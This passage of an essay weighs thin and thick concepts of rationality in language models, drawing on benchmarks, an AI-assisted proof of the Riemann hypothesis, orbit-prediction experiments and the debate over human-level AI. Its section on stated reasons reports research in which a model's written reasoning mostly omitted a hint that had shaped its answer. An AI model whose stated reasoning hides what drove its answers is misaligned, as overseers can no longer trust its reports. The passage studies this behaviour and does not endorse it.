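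A choice should also stay the same when the wording changes. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests this in its Decision Index by reordering or rewording the options, or by negating the question. A model scores zero on a question if its most probable option changes. Otherwise, it loses points according to how much that option's probability changes. With two options, chance is 0.5. If a model gives the same option a probability of 0.9 in one wording and 0.7 in another, these are 80% and 40% of the way from chance to certainty, and the model scores 60 out of 100.

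The same index scores probabilities. If a model gives its chosen answer the probability p, it scores

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Take a set of questions that the model gets right half the time. If it gives its answers a probability of 0.9, it scores 99.5 when it is right and 9.5 when it is wrong, an average of 54.5. If it gives them 0.5, it scores 87.5 and 37.5, an average of 62.5. A model therefore does best by giving probabilities that match how often it is right, which is exactly what a thin concept requires of a predictor.

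Many language models instead give confident answers to questions they can't answer correctly. Another of the company's tests, AA-Omniscience, consists of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. The rate is 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but only 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. Out of every 100 questions, Argon got 48 right and about 2 wrong, while Carbon got 58 right and about 5 wrong.

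On a thin concept of rationality, guessing can be rational. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing right. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and the model should decline. Someone who relies on the answers will usually want the model to decline, but the guessing rate alone doesn't show that the model chose bad means to its own goal.

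Guessing looks worse on a thick concept of rationality that requires care about the truth than on a thin one. More capable models do not reliably guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and Carbon guesses more often than Argon. But Argon's low rate of guessing is not evidence that it cares about the truth, because engineers can reward a model for declining to answer, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

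### The range of tasks

An AGI needs a wide range of abilities as well as accurate probabilities. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents freelance projects that professionals had already completed for pay. In October 2025, human reviewers judged the best agent's work at least as good as the professional's in 2.5% of the projects. The Chinese news site DoNews (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 raised the record from 4.17% to 16.1% in July 2026. It listed architecture, graphic design and animation among the projects.

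This is more than a sixfold increase in about eight months, in work that has little to do with proofs or programming. The increase is a problem for pessimists who think that machines cannot tell what is relevant, because a client's brief leaves a great deal unsaid and a designer has to work out which omissions matter. Pessimists can point to the projects at which the agents fail, but they would then have to explain why those projects require judgement and the successful ones do not. The index measures finished work, so it does not show whether the agents understand what they are making.

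Succeeding at individual projects is also different from being a good colleague. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the paper's standard for an employee. This is compatible with the freelance results, because an employer has to be able to rely on nearly all of someone's work.

Language models can control robots to some extent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on the first version of a robotics test by Artificial Analysis, which says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can now perform most of the test's basic tasks. Dreyfus might have found this more surprising than success in mathematics, since he thought computers were worst at the abilities that people share with animals. But performing basic tasks is still far short of what an animal can do.

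### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A mathematical proof is perhaps the clearest case of having good reasons for a belief. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which had become the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis states where a certain function equals zero, and this limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that a standard formula gives their number to within about 1.1 million.

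The proof grew out of an older one, of a similar hypothesis for function fields, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov found a simple way to prove that hypothesis by constructing a function that is zero several times over at every point he wanted to count. This helps because a polynomial of degree 1,000 can have at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero ten times over at each of the points, there can be at most 100 points. But whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to being zero ten times over.

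*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, which describes how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge was combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. This led them to chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link would do the job of one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested that the chain for a sum of length X should have √X links. Alpöge reports tens of such moments and says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

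They released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. They confirmed that the code compiled, that its final theorem was exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent programs accepted every step. Two of these programs come with a proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

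A reader can therefore trace the reasons for any step back to the axioms, which few human proofs allow. But a chain of reasons can establish that a theorem is true without making clear why. Rubinstein began writing a guide for human readers. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen claims that it did not prove.

A pessimist can therefore say that understanding is missing. It is certainly missing from the programs that checked the proof. Like Searle in his room, they match symbols by shape, and nobody thinks they understand number theory. But they did not find the proof. Finding it required picking out promising ideas from a vast number of possible ones, an ability that Larson said nobody knew how to program. Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain looks like a good guess of this kind. Searle could reply that a program can make good guesses without understanding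 them. No proof could refute him, because his argument already allows for a program that answers as well as any person.

The result doesn't refute Lucas either, because he argued from sentences that a machine's formal system cannot prove, and Lean's axioms turned out to be enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The result is harder to reconcile with Penrose's view that mathematicians rely on a kind of understanding that no computation provides. His defenders would have to say that Alpöge supplied all the understanding, but Alpöge describes the work very differently.

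The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a more practical objection in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), arguing that an AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it. He adds that the proof relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over many years. Most fields have nothing comparable, and Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little else. Two days after the announcement, he also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof, which is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's account of the theta lifts.

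The objection about guidance proves little about understanding, since mathematicians also guide one another. The objection about automatic checkers is stronger, because it supports Negarestani's view that induction needs help from other methods and gives reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to subjects where nobody can check an answer automatically. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) considers the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The freelance results suggest that the models' abilities extend beyond mathematics but are much less reliable there.

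Claude itself did not expect the proof. Mowshowitz reports that a Claude model put the probability of a solution within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Human forecasters had also expected a much later solution, in about 2035. Claude later recognised that its worst mistake was failing to treat the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about a proof when one may already exist. A forecaster who missed this clue would do badly by the thin standard of prediction. Dreyfus also thought a program would miss this kind of clue, because it is not part of the problem as stated.

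### Predicting orbits without finding the force

Deutsch distinguished a correct prediction from an explanation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) devised a test for the difference. They trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on up to 20 billion tokens of data on planetary orbits. The transformer learned to predict planets' positions very accurately.

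Johannes Kepler could also predict where planets would be, by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance therefore divides the force by four. A network that had learned this law while training to predict orbits should be able to apply it to other tasks.

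The researchers trained the network a little further on a related task, predicting the force on a planet. They examined how it generalised, because what a learner concludes from a few examples reveals its inductive bias. They expressed the network's predictions as a law using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The formula was nonsensical, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

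Similarly, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello tended to treat two different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. This is understandable, because the network only had to predict legal moves and could often do so without distinguishing the positions.

These results count against the idea that accurate prediction automatically brings understanding. They also show that a lack of understanding can matter even on a thin concept of rationality, since the network predicted badly as soon as the task changed. If explanations help a predictor handle new tasks, an inductivist has a reason to want them too.

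But a suitable inductive bias was enough to overcome the failure, so it was not a limit on induction as such. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer learned to fit ellipses once it treated positions as continuous quantities, rather than as separate tokens, and trained on slightly noisy data. When it was also restricted to the most recent positions, it could no longer rely on the overall shape of the orbit, and something corresponding to Newton's force appeared in its internal calculations. However, the researchers already knew that a planet's next movement depends only on its present state, and Newton had no such guidance.

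The two experiments are evidence about what prediction alone produces in a small network. They do not show what further training and tools can add. Neither involved a system like Fable or Astra, which has read about Newton's law and can write a program that applies it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these two models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing.

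### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Many thick concepts of rationality require a being to hold its beliefs because of its reasons, so it matters whether the written reasoning leads to the answer. If a juror votes to convict because she dislikes the defendant's face, and then cites the fingerprints, she has given a good reason that did not lead to her vote.

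One can test whether a model's stated reasoning is honest by slipping a hint into a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint must have influenced it, and honest reasoning would mention it. When researchers at Anthropic tried this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. Rakshit and colleagues found a different gap, in which GPT-4o's reasoning mentioned values that its advice left out.

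These experiments used older models, and they don't show that written reasoning is useless. When a model multiplies two long numbers step by step, changing an intermediate result will usually change the answer. So written reasoning can produce the answer in one case and merely accompany it in another. Under the thin concept, this difference doesn't matter as long as the answers are good. People also misreport why they did things, so a thick concept that required perfect self-knowledge would exclude them too.

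For some purposes, it matters little whether Claude's written reasoning describes how it found a proof. Lean's check of the Riemann proof would give the same result either way. The reasons given in the proof support the theorem, and anyone can inspect them. It is still uncertain whether they were Claude's reasons for believing the theorem, if Claude believes anything.

### Whether norms of rationality apply to language models

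A system can produce contradictory sentences without being irrational, as Brandom's parrot would if it squawked "green" and then "blue". *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) considers whether the same is true of language models. It focuses on norms of coherence, such as the requirement not to believe both a claim and its negation.

To apply such norms to degrees of belief, they need to measure how strongly a model believes something, and they propose to do this using the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. In a simplified version, one asks the model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Suppose it assigns "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" a probability of 0.08, with the rest going to other words. Dividing 0.72 by the two answers' total of 0.80 gives 0.9, so the model believes the claim to degree 0.9. To be coherent, it should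 believe to degree 0.1 that Canberra is not the capital.

Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these norms apply to some language models but not to others. One way to separate the two groups is by stage of training. A model that has had only pretraining should continue a flat-earther's pamphlet by claiming that the earth is flat, and an astronomy textbook by claiming that it is round. Both continuations are correct by the standard of its training, which is to match the text. If a model trained to give true answers makes both claims, at least one of its answers fails the standard it was trained to meet.

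This would make some models answerable to a standard of coherence, which is part of what a thick concept requires. But perhaps only the people who trained the model hold it to that standard. Cantwell Smith would say the model does not care about meeting it. A more practical test, suggested by Brandom's account, is whether the model defends its claims when someone challenges them and withdraws those it can't defend.

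### The dispute over human-level intelligence

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen published a comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and answered that it does. They understand general intelligence as reasonably deep competence across many kinds of task. On this view, it does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, which no human has. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that we are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

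This is a thin standard, because it depends on what a system can do. The evidence for breadth was weaker when the comment appeared than it is now, as the best AI agent still failed at more than 95% of the freelance projects. Most people would also fail at nearly all of them, since hardly anyone could work as an architect, an animator and a graphic designer, so the result is less damaging than it sounds. But it shows that "human-level" is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues have a good case if an AGI has to match the range of a typical person, but even Fable 5.2 falls short if an AGI has to match the combined range of all people.

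A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The objection has some force. A system is generally intelligent in an ordinary sense if it isn't confined to one kind of task, as a chess program is. But people often use "AGI" to mean a definite threshold that a machine has either crossed or not, and flexibility alone doesn't establish that a system has crossed it. The post mainly objects to the question itself, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument that intelligence has no single scale is a reason to agree.

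Another critic's post, *To what extent is it true that "All intelligence, human or artificial …"*, questions the comment's claim that all intelligence must extract structure from correlational data. If the claim were true, the inductivists would be right about where intelligence comes from. There is good reason to question it, because correlations often fail to show what causes what. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but pushing it down does not bring rain. A child who plays with the needle can find this out, whereas someone who only watches it may not.

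Language models can experiment too. In reinforcement learning they act and get feedback on the results, and with tools they can run a program, change a line and run it again. So the sentence seems wrong about recent AI as well as about people. This mistake barely weakens the inductivists' position, though, because someone who learns from an experiment still has to infer that the next case will go the same way.
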